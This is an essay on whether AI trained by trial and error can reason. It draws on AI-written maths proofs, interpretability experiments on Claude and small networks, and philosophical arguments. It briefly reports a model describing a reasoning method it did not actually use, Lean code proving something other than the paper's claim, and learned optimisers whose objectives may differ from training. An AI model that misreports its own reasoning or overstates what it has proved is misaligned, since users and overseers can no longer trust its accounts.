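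OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found 7 that seemed relevant to him. A computer had formally verified only one of them.

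By late November, mathematicians were still far from finishing their assessment of the whole batch. Sutherland thought most of the results would be correct or fixable but some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the writing as AI slop, while Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era for mathematics. None of the three could have read more than a fraction of the batch closely.

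Proofs written by language models are also unusually tiring to check. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford helps run First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test models on research problems. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he says the models make mistakes that no human who understood the vocabulary would make. Experts are used to looking for the errors that other experts make, so they can easily miss a strange error in a fluent proof. In its summary of the project's first official round, Scientific American described language models as useful but deeply flawed research assistants.

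### What a computer-checked proof establishes

The best answer to this problem is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, regardless of how persuasive the proof sounds or who wrote it.

Roughly two fifths of OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, warns that AI-written Lean code should be tested before anyone relies on it, and says that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's release. Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs, has had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through. But the more common danger is that the code proves something other than what the paper claims.

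Xena, quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), counts 290 results with Lean code and finds that in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. The other 250 or so results, roughly a third of the release, have code that at least addresses the main claim.

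A mismatch can be harder to spot than a missing theorem. Suppose the code is meant to show that every "good" function has some property, but a mistake in the definition of "good" means that no function qualifies. The theorem is then true, because there are no good functions to contradict it, and the kernel will accept the proof. Someone who understands the subject has to read the definitions to catch the mistake.

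The proof OpenAI announced in September for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, had a milder version of this trouble. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two proofs.

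The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is more serious. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists in the strict mathematical sense, which is part of another prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists convened by the company checked that the Lean statement matched the problem and accepted it, but said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes the weak form of existence that OpenAI proved, unless the proof also establishes further properties. If he is right, the announcement was misleading even though the kernel checked the proof correctly.

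The strongest case so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, has consequences for how often prime numbers occur. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no ordinary paper. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit organisation behind Lean ran the code through its checker the next day and declared "full confidence" in the proof. Versions of the checker exist in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians used several checkers, which all accepted the proof.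 Experts were still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI.

The Riemann Hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, so people can check the statement even though nobody can read the proof, and a mismatch of the Yang–Mills kind is much less likely. It's less clear how much of the achievement is Claude's, because a professional mathematician worked with it and has not yet published an account of the ideas in the proof. The result is therefore a measure of their joint work, not a score for the model alone.

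### What "human-written" still means

Most benchmarks are like the sceptic's combination lock, whose maker chose the combination, because someone wrote down the right answers before any model saw the questions. A model might then pass because it has read the answers or learned the habits of the people who wrote them. Eryk Salvaggio complains that developers build systems with the same tests that are later used to judge them, which is a serious objection to these benchmarks.

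For an open problem, people supply the question and the rules for recognising an answer, but not the answer itself. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis without being able to prove it, and the Lean kernel contains nothing about zeros or primes. Even if developers had trained Claude on millions of problems that Lean marked, the training could not have included a proof that did not exist. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so the difficulty was in proving it rather than guessing whether it was true. If "human-written test" means only that people decide what counts as a proof, then human mathematicians work under a human-written test too.

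Trial and error may still have produced these results. Thousands of OpenAI's attempts failed, and a perfect checker makes it safe to try many things and keep what passes. But a checker can only reject bad candidates, so the method works only if the model's attempts are far better than random text.

People may not have written all the questions in OpenAI's release. Infobae reports that several mathematicians found some of them so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, Roitblat's claim that people have to frame the problem is weaker, though a model that picks its own questions can also pick ones that suit it.

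Mathematics is unusual in having a checker this good. A kernel can't check a business plan or a medical diagnosis, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that a system could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

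## Does training leave behind reasoning or a store of tricks?

Even a perfectly marked test shows only which answers a model got right. A model that memorised those answers would get the same score as one that worked them out.

The sceptical claim describes how developers find a model, not what the model does afterwards. When training ends, gradient descent stops and the parameters stay fixed. The model then turns each input into an output by following whatever procedure the parameters encode. That procedure could be a table of answers, a collection of shortcuts or a general method, and a search that keeps whatever scores best could in principle find any of them. Researchers have to look inside the model to learn which one it found.

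### How to look inside

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Suppose we ask a language model, "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" and it answers 8. It may have first identified the animal as a spider and then recalled how many legs spiders have, or it may have just associated webs and legs with the number 8.

To investigate this, researchers can train a probe, a simple program that tries to read a fact such as "spider" from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not be using it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same activations can fit several descriptions of the world, and a probe can't show which one the network relies on.

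A stronger test is to replace the activations for "spider" with those for "ant" while the model runs. If the answer changes to 6, the model was probably using the animal to work out the number of legs. Researchers can also trace a circuit, which means following how each part of the network affects the next to reconstruct a chain of steps. They then alter those steps to check the reconstruction.

### A network that adds by turning

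The best-understood example is a tiny network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition on a clock face numbered from 0 to 112. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon memorised the training pairs but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent.

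A table of memorised answers could not have done that. Nanda's group found that the network was turning numbers into angles. To add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, we can turn the hand by 270 degrees and then by 150. The total is 420 degrees, or one full turn and 60 degrees more, so the hand points to 2. The network did this with sines and cosines, which it combined using a rule from school trigonometry,

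cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,

and the matching rule for sines. It then scored every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and A + B, which is largest when the two coincide.

A single clock isn't reliable enough, because some wrong answers land very close to the right one. The network mainly used five clocks, on which adding 1 turned the hand by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a circle. On the first clock, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 steps of 14/113 make 112/113 of a circle, almost a full turn. If all five clocks count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores only about 1.4.

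When the researchers removed those five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it. They also replaced the network's final scores with scores calculated from the formula, and the loss on the test pairs fell.

Nobody had given the network any trigonometry. Training only lowered its loss on about 3,800 sums, with a penalty on large parameters, and this produced a method that worked on the other 9,000. The penalty, which people chose to add, mattered because networks trained without it did not go on to generalise.

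Later studies suggest that this method is common but not inevitable. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led networks to learn different mechanisms for the same task. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric rules in an image generator trained to do the sums with pictures instead of symbols.

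### Unwritten steps in language models

Researchers have reconstructed parts of what some language models do, though the models are far too large for anyone to work out completely. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published such reconstructions for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found activity representing Texas as an intermediate step to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found that the model had chosen a rhyming word before it began writing the line that ended with it. The published examples are successes from a method that gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

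Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested this kind of hidden step more systematically on newer Claude models. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they used backpropagation to calculate how a small change in the activations would change the model's chance of producing that word, immediately or later. They averaged this over a thousand passages of text to get a direction in the activations for each word. Researchers can use these directions to read which words are active inside the model, or to swap one word for another.

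When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" was active inside it, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In a couplet whose first line ended in "night", the model had planned to end the second line with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the planned word for "light", it wrote "the morning light", so the planned ending had also affected the word before it.

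Across 50 questions with one unwritten step, the swap produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also tried the same kind of swap in prompts that asked for different facts about the same thing. Replacing France with China changed the answers for capital, language and continent to China's. But only 76 of the 192 swaps in this test, which also covered animals, months and numbers, worked, or 101 at double strength. The method worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

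A successful swap could be misleading, because if the activations for "spider" resemble those for "8", replacing the spider may also replace the answer by accident. Gurnee's group therefore compared swapping the animal with swapping the number directly. Swapping the animal took effect earlier in the network, as we would expect if the model identified the animal first and used it to find the number.

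Anthropic was studying its own models, so outside checks matter. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda describes a partial replication on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now works at Google DeepMind, was persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results. His team could not replicate the poetry and arithmetic experiments, possibly because Qwen is weaker or because the team made a mistake. The results for questions with an unwritten step were also inconclusive, because swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, as the accidental explanation predicts. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy, but until someone repeats the test with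 harder ones, the best evidence for these particular steps comes from Claude.

### The same model does both

Gurnee's group also tested what Claude could do without this working memory. At each point in the text, they removed the ten most active words from it, except for any the model was about to write. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions with several steps fell nearly to zero, and its summaries and rhyming poems became worse than those of a much smaller model.

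One of the tests Claude still passed was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, which developers have often used to advertise their models. If a model can pass that exam with its working memory suppressed, a high score is weak evidence of the kind of reasoning that working memory supports.

A model can also use a single piece of knowledge in both ways. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked Claude to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. Claude practises continuing text more than anything else in pretraining, and it seems to have a separate, more automatic route for it.

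### Shortcuts that add up

Ordinary arithmetic looks more like a collection of tricks. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues reported that several language models did sums with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as a number falling within a certain range, and made answers that fitted those patterns more likely. For 47 + 35, one rule might favour answers in the eighties and another answers ending in 2, which together leave only 82.

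Lindsey's group found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers using two pathways, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of carrying the one. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence of what it did.

A bag of heuristics can be as good as a general method, depending on how far the combination extends beyond the training data. The clock network also combined five clues, none of which was reliable alone. Its method works for any pair of numbers below 113, while a rule tied to a particular range is useless outside it.

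### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to predict data accurately also learns the law behind the data. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the shape of planetary orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. Vafa's group trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

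They then trained the model a little further, to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. If the model had been using this law to predict orbits, it should have needed only a few examples to calculate forces. Its predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to describe them, and got a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems. None was Newton's, and three didn't include distance at all.

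The formulas mean little, because such a program will find some formula for almost any set of predictions. But when the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time, so the failure was in what the transformer had learned.

Their experiments with Othello suggest why this happens. The models had to predict moves in this board game, in which players take turns placing discs, from the moves so far. About 90 per cent of their top predictions were legal. When the researchers trained a model further to reconstruct the board, its board was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Predicting legal moves doesn't require knowing the whole board, so the models could do well in training without keeping track of all of it.

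Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbit model had failed because of how Vafa's group had set it up. The group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model started training with no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had only partly learned this, so a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. Because the model couldn't measure distance, it had little chance of discovering a law that depends on it.

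They gave the model ordinary coordinates instead of tokens, added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up, and limited how many past positions the model could use. The model learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had, when it could use many past positions, but it developed an internal representation of the force when it could use only a few.

We can see why a short history helps by writing out the next position. Over a short time step Δt, it is approximately

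next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt².

Predicting the next position requires the two latest positions and the acceleration, which depends on the force. A model given only those two positions has to compute something equivalent to the force, while a model given a long history can continue the curve without doing so.

So transformers can learn Newton's approach from data, and the original failure was not a general limit of transformers. But Liu and colleagues already knew the law and chose settings that suited it. Their basic dataset was also simpler, with a single planet and a sun of constant mass, so the model did not have to learn how force depends on mass. Their result supports both the claim that training can find real structure and the sceptic's point that human choices influence whether it does.

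In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared pairs of small networks that drew the same picture, such as a skull. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly picked the images they liked from a set of random variations. The other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture. The outputs were nearly identical, but changing a single parameter in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth, while changing one in the other network tended to distort unrelated parts of the image. Kumar's group described the second kind of network as fractured, because information that belonged together was split up inside it.

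In this case, the network with the tidier structure came from random variation and selection, the process the sceptic considers least likely to produce anything intelligent. However, each network had to draw only one picture, so training didn't require it to learn what skulls have in common. Kumar's group suspects that large models have the same problem, but these experiments don't test that.

### Can observations teach cause and effect?

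Judea Pearl bases his remark that deep learning is "just curve fitting" on the limits of what data can establish, however much of it there is. He distinguishes three kinds of question: what we can expect when we see something, what would happen if we did something, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. Observations alone can answer the first kind, but the other two require assumptions about what causes what.

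Suppose that a barometer falls on half of all days and that a storm follows on exactly those days. The barometer might cause the storms, or low air pressure might cause both. If we pushed the needle down by hand every day, there would be a storm every day in the first case and on half of all days in the second. A program that has seen only the records can't tell which explanation is true, however many years they cover, because the records would be identical in both cases.

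The argument is sound, but it applies only to learning from passive observations without causal assumptions. Much pretraining text describes what happened when somebody intervened, as in reports of medical trials, repair manuals and accounts of failed experiments. A model can learn from such text that moving a barometer's needle doesn't affect the weather. AI agents can also intervene themselves, as Andrej Karpathy's coding agent did each time it changed the training code and observed the result.

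Pearl's third kind of question is harder, because even experiments may not settle it. Suppose half the patients in a drug trial die, both among those who take the drug and among those who don't. The results would be the same whether the drug did nothing or saved every patient who would have died without it and killed every patient who would have lived. To choose between these explanations, we need to know how the drug works. Human researchers face the same limit, so it isn't a weakness specific to machine learning.

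It is still unclear how well models use causal information in new situations. A model could repeat the conclusions of a thousand trials without being able to predict the result of the next one. Pearl's argument doesn't settle this, because it is about what anyone can conclude from the data, not what a particular network does with them.

Researchers who study models rely on the same distinction. A probe shows that some activity in the model correlates with the word "spider", but researchers have to change that activity to find out whether it affects the answer.

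### Does a trained model search for answers itself?

Training is a search, but the model it produces may not search for anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in a bottle very well because a person looked through possible designs and chose a good one, but the cap itself doesn't consider any alternatives.

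"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A trained network that does this is a learned optimiser. Learned optimisers matter to arguments about risk because their objectives may differ from the ones used in training. We can't identify one from good results alone, because the definition depends on how the network works inside. Most image classifiers, for example, are probably more like a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for a way to do so.

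Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect learned optimisers. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a compact way to encode complicated behaviour. A table with the best route through every possible maze would be enormous, but a program that searches for a route needs only a few dozen lines and also works on new mazes.

The essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* objects that a short program can take a long time to run. A network has a fixed amount of computation for each output. The essay's illustration allows at most 50 sequential steps and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Chess positions often have about 30 legal moves, so checking every sequence four moves deep, counting both players' moves, means examining 30⁴, or 810,000, positions. A network might do better to use its limited computation on good rules of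 thumb. The essay grants that search could still work better on problems with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". The essay uses it only for methods that evaluate many candidates before choosing one. John Wentworth, in his response, uses it for any general method that takes a problem and finds a good solution. Under the narrower definition, even human chess players hardly search, because they examine far fewer positions than a chess program does.

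The objection also concerns a single pass through the network. Models that write out their reasoning make a new pass for every token and can use what they wrote earlier, so they have many more steps to try an approach and abandon it. In Gurnee's experiments, removing Claude's working memory hurt its performance on school mathematics problems much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

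The clearest evidence that a network can look ahead within a single pass comes from chess. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without the search that normally assists it. They selected positions in which the network had found one clearly best line of play. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92 per cent accuracy. Interfering with the activations for the squares involved in future moves damaged the network's choice of its next move much more than interfering elsewhere usually did, so the network was using this information.

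This network learned partly by imitating the results of a search program, which may have encouraged it to look ahead. Following one good line of play is also a weaker ability than comparing many. When Claude planned its rhymes, it similarly chose an ending and wrote towards it, but the swaps didn't show it weighing one ending against another. Neither experiment identified the kind of internal objective that Hubinger's definition requires.

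## Does an origin in trial and error rule out intelligence?

Researchers have worked out only small parts of what happens inside language models. A sceptic might reply that nobody needs to look, because trial and error could never have put intelligence there in the first place. Written out in full, the inference is:

1. Trial and error produced the model.
2. Trial and error involves no understanding of what it produces.
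3. A process that involves no understanding cannot produce something that understands.
4. So the model understands nothing and is not intelligent.

Gradient descent calculates which way to change the parameters, so we could object that it isn't blind trial and error. But it doesn't understand spiders or France either, so the sceptic can replace "trial and error" with "a mechanical process" and argue as before. The dispute depends on whether understanding can come from a process that has none.

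Evolution shows that trial and error can produce intelligence. Mutations occur regardless of what an animal needs, and natural selection preserves those whose carriers leave more offspring. This process involves no foresight, yet it produced human brains. Anyone who accepts that people are intelligent and evolved this way has to give up the premise that understanding can only come from something that already understands.

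Evolution also shows that a search can produce abilities its score doesn't reward. Natural selection favored traits that helped our ancestors reproduce, and the ability to do calculus wasn't one of them. Presumably some of the abilities that helped them make tools and live in groups also work for mathematics.

Evolution shows that an origin in trial and error doesn't rule out intelligence, but it gives no assurance that machine learning will succeed too. One example shows that something can happen, but it is little evidence of how often it does. Evolution has also produced millions of species that can't do algebra. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that even our own existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. If it evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered how likely it was would still live on one of those planets.

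### Search as a part of thinking

Some founders of AI research went further and argued that thinking involves search. Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work underlies modern computing, suggested in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. He compared the searches that brains carry out with the evolutionary search for successful combinations of genes and a community's cultural search for new techniques. Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, a field that breeds programs by mutation and selection, lists all three in its entry for the report.

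In 1950 Turing proposed building a machine with a mind like a child's and educating it. He compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it. He also described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. This is close to the sceptic's description of AI training, but Turing offered it as a plan for making a machine intelligent.

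Turing didn't think rewards and punishments would be enough, because they give a pupil very little information. In modern terms, a mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit, however long the answer is, while a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry nearly 17 bits. He therefore wanted the teacher to have other ways to communicate too, such as instructions in a symbolic language.

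The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the idea a general form in 1960, under the name "blind variation and selective retention". It requires a way of producing variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of keeping the ones selected. Campbell called variations "blind" if they are produced without advance knowledge of which will work, even if some are more likely than others. He accepted that much of what animals and people do looks far from blind, but he argued that the abilities behind it came from earlier trial and error. For example, an animal that can see doesn't have to find a wall by walking into it, but its eyes are the product of blind trials over millions of years.

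*Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1975), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, gives a reason to expect intelligence to come from trial and error. The law of effect is the principle that animals repeat behaviour that has succeeded and abandon behaviour that has failed. Dennett starts from the idea that psychology has to explain intelligence without assuming it. If we explain a person's cleverness by a clever mechanism in the head, we then have to explain the mechanism, so the explanation must eventually reach parts that aren't clever. For Dennett, such parts can together produce something clever by generating options and testing them. If he is right that the explanation must end in unintelligent parts, the sceptic's premise that intelligence can't come from an unintelligent process would make every intelligence impossible to explain, including our own.

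Dennett's wider claim, that some process of generating and testing lies behind every adaptive improvement, is more doubtful. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, points to classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food, and they didn't have to try anything to learn it. A very simple mechanism is enough for this kind of learning. Suppose neuron A can already make neuron C fire, and neuron B tends to fire at the same time as A. If connections strengthen between neurons that fire together, B will eventually be able to make C fire without A.

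Godfrey-Smith, drawing on a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates, notes that even a worm with 302 neurons can learn by classical conditioning. Researchers have reported trial-and-error learning in fewer animals. Spiders and wasps, for example, have shown classical conditioning but not learning from the results of their own actions. This may only be because nobody has done the right experiment. Still, the pattern suggests that trial and error is the more demanding way to learn, although sceptics treat it as crude. Pretraining is also more like classical conditioning, since the model learns what tends to follow what without attempting anything.

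Animals also differ in how much trial and error they need. Suppose the wind shakes a branch and fruit falls. An animal that learns only from the results of its own actions will start shaking branches for fruit only after it happens to shake one and fruit falls. An animal that understands causes can watch the wind and then shake the branch itself. In 2014, Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a similar problem with a puzzle box. The crows repeated actions that had got them food but didn't learn the solution by watching, as two-year-old children did. Evolution produced both the crows and the children, so we have to explain the difference by what each can do, not by whether a blind process produced them.

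### Why less search can mean more intelligence

The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed the heuristic search hypothesis in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), which holds that an intelligent system solves problems by generating possible solutions and modifying them until one passes a test. This is close to the sceptic's account of AI, but they added that the amount of search is no measure of intelligence, which lies in "making wise choices of what to do next".

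They illustrated this with school algebra. Take the equation

12x + 5 = 5x + 96.

We could try whole numbers from zero upwards and reach the answer, 13, on the fourteenth guess. Or we could subtract 5x from both sides, subtract 5, and divide by 7. Each step keeps the solution the same and brings the equation closer to the form "x = a number". If the answer were 13,000, guessing would take 13,001 attempts and algebra would still take three steps. Newell and Simon counted both methods as search, but they wouldn't call the guesser intelligent.

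Algebra works because the problem has a structure that we can use. Newell and Simon argued that if the solutions to a problem were scattered completely at random, no method could do better than any other, though one searcher might be luckier. The combination lock is therefore a misleading comparison for pretraining. A well-made lock gives no sign that a wrong combination is nearly right, so intelligence wouldn't reduce the number of tries needed on average. In pretraining, the algorithm can use the slope of the loss to work out which way to adjust the model.

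In chess, the structure is harder to exploit. Still, considering only the three most promising of about 30 moves at each turn cuts a search four moves deep from 810,000 lines of play to 81. Newell and Simon reported that chess programs sometimes examined a million branches or more, while the strongest human players seldom examined more than a hundred. They thought brute force was an unpromising way to play good chess.

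They were wrong about that. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. But by their standard, Deep Blue was the less intelligent player. A sceptic can fairly cite this match, because it shows that a huge amount of search can produce an impressive result with comparatively little judgement about where to look.

AlphaZero, a later program from Google DeepMind, is a better example of what training can add. It started with the rules of chess and random moves, and improved by playing against itself. DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess programs, while examining about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. The programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the comparison isn't perfect, but extensive trial and error in training had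 produced a program that needed far less trial and error during play.

The philosopher Jacob Browning sees the same pattern in human thought. According to Gardels in *AI May Be Smarter Than We Think*, Browning believes that "mindless" trial and error drives both evolution and AI, and that conscious thought helps mainly by reducing the number of failures. People can simulate a trial that might kill them instead of attempting it, and they can teach others what has already worked. Language models benefit from teaching in a similar way, because they learn from text that records the results of many trials people have made.

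The puzzle about covering a cut chequerboard with dominoes is a harder case. Roitblat uses it as an example of an insight that no step-by-step procedure could produce. Newell and Simon, who had used the puzzle earlier, said they would give high marks to any system that thought of looking at the colours of the squares. But they suspected that this might also be a search, through different ways of describing the problem instead of different arrangements of dominoes. They admitted that hardly anyone had studied how such a search would work, so their suggestion does not answer Roitblat.

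### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block challenged this tradition in another way in 1981. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit in an hour. Their machine looks up the conversation so far in this list and gives the next line. It could pass for a person, but Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how something produces its behaviour, as well as on the behaviour itself.

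Block's machine supports the sceptic's distrust of test scores, because a system could pass a conversational test without thinking. It doesn't support the inference from an origin in trial and error to a lack of intelligence. Block objects to how the machine works now, and the machine would be just as unintelligent if evolution had somehow produced its list of replies.

Real language models also can't work like Block's machine. Suppose a questioner could say any of 1,000 sensible things at each of 20 turns. The machine's list of replies would have to cover 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds about 5 × 10¹¹ bits. It must therefore produce most of its replies from something much more compact than a list, although this could still be a large collection of shortcuts. The size of the list doesn't refute Block, because his point about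 what "intelligent" means requires only that such a machine be possible in principle.

The physicist David Deutsch raises a different objection in essays published in 2012 and 2019. He argues that the central ability of a general intelligence is to create new explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks people do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses. They can also criticise the standards they use, or decide that they were asking the wrong question. Deutsch thinks a program that only pursues a reward someone else has chosen can't do this, so better reward-driven training won't lead to a general intelligence.

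Deutsch objects to a standard that someone has fixed from outside, not to trial and error itself. Guessing and criticising is a form of trial and error, and he describes biological evolution as creating knowledge through variation and selection. But our ancestors didn't choose the standard they were selected by either. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, and it still produced people who question their own aims and sometimes decide not to have children. So a fixed reward during training doesn't prove that the trained system can only pursue that reward. As Deutsch could reply, nobody knows how evolution achieved this. That is a good reason to doubt that today's methods will achieve it, but it doesn't show that they can't.

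### Is training more like evolution or more like growing up?

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks evolution is the wrong comparison for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) divides the analogy into three parts: an automated search finds a second algorithm, the search does most of the design work, and the second algorithm is intelligent without further help from the search. Byrnes doubts that all three will be true of AGI.

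Byrnes prefers to compare the human genome with the code that engineers write, a person's learning over a lifetime with training, and an adult with the trained model. In this comparison, engineers play evolution's role. The comparison is plausible because the genome is too small to specify the brain's connections one by one. It has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, while an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, or about 17,000 for every bit. Genes can still specify rules for growth and learning, much as the code for a training run does.

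Byrnes also draws on the history of engineering. People who wanted to build flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics, then built and tested designs, rather than breeding wings over thousands of generations. He argues that automated search is best for producing things that are quick to run and too complicated for people to design, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, are based on fairly simple principles but can take weeks to run, so he expected people to design the one behind AGI.

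The line between the two has since become less clear. For example, an automated search produced the reinforcement-learning rule that Oh and colleagues reported in 2025. But people designed the main learning algorithms behind language models such as Olmo 3, so his comparison still describes most of what happens.

If Byrnes is right, we can learn less from evolution about how AI will develop or how long it will take. But evolution is still a counterexample to the sceptic's premise, because a counterexample to a general rule doesn't have to resemble the case we care about. And if training resembles a childhood, as Byrnes suggests, then having learned from examples and corrections no more rules out intelligence in a model than it does in an adult.

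But his comparison does bring out an important difference between how people and language models learn. A person working on a hard problem keeps learning, and can use what she understood five minutes ago to understand something else. Byrnes says that without this updating, a person would be like an amnesiac. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it has to rely on the text in front of it. Byrnes granted that GPT-3, an early large language model, did something like learning as it processed text, but he doubted that this would be enough for AGI.

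### A test that nobody wrote

A more serious difference between evolution and machine learning is that nobody wrote evolution's test. Animals had to survive whatever happened, including things that had never happened before, whereas AI training uses problems that people set up in advance, with fixed scoring rules. Perhaps human intelligence came from evolution's open-ended test, and training on closed problems can't reproduce it.

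*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) develops this criticism in detail, using a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Risk is uncertainty we can measure, such as the chance of rolling a six. Knightian uncertainty covers possibilities we can't put a probability on, often because nobody has thought of them. Before anyone invented the wheel, for example, nobody could have estimated the chance of its invention, because describing it well enough to do so would have meant inventing it.

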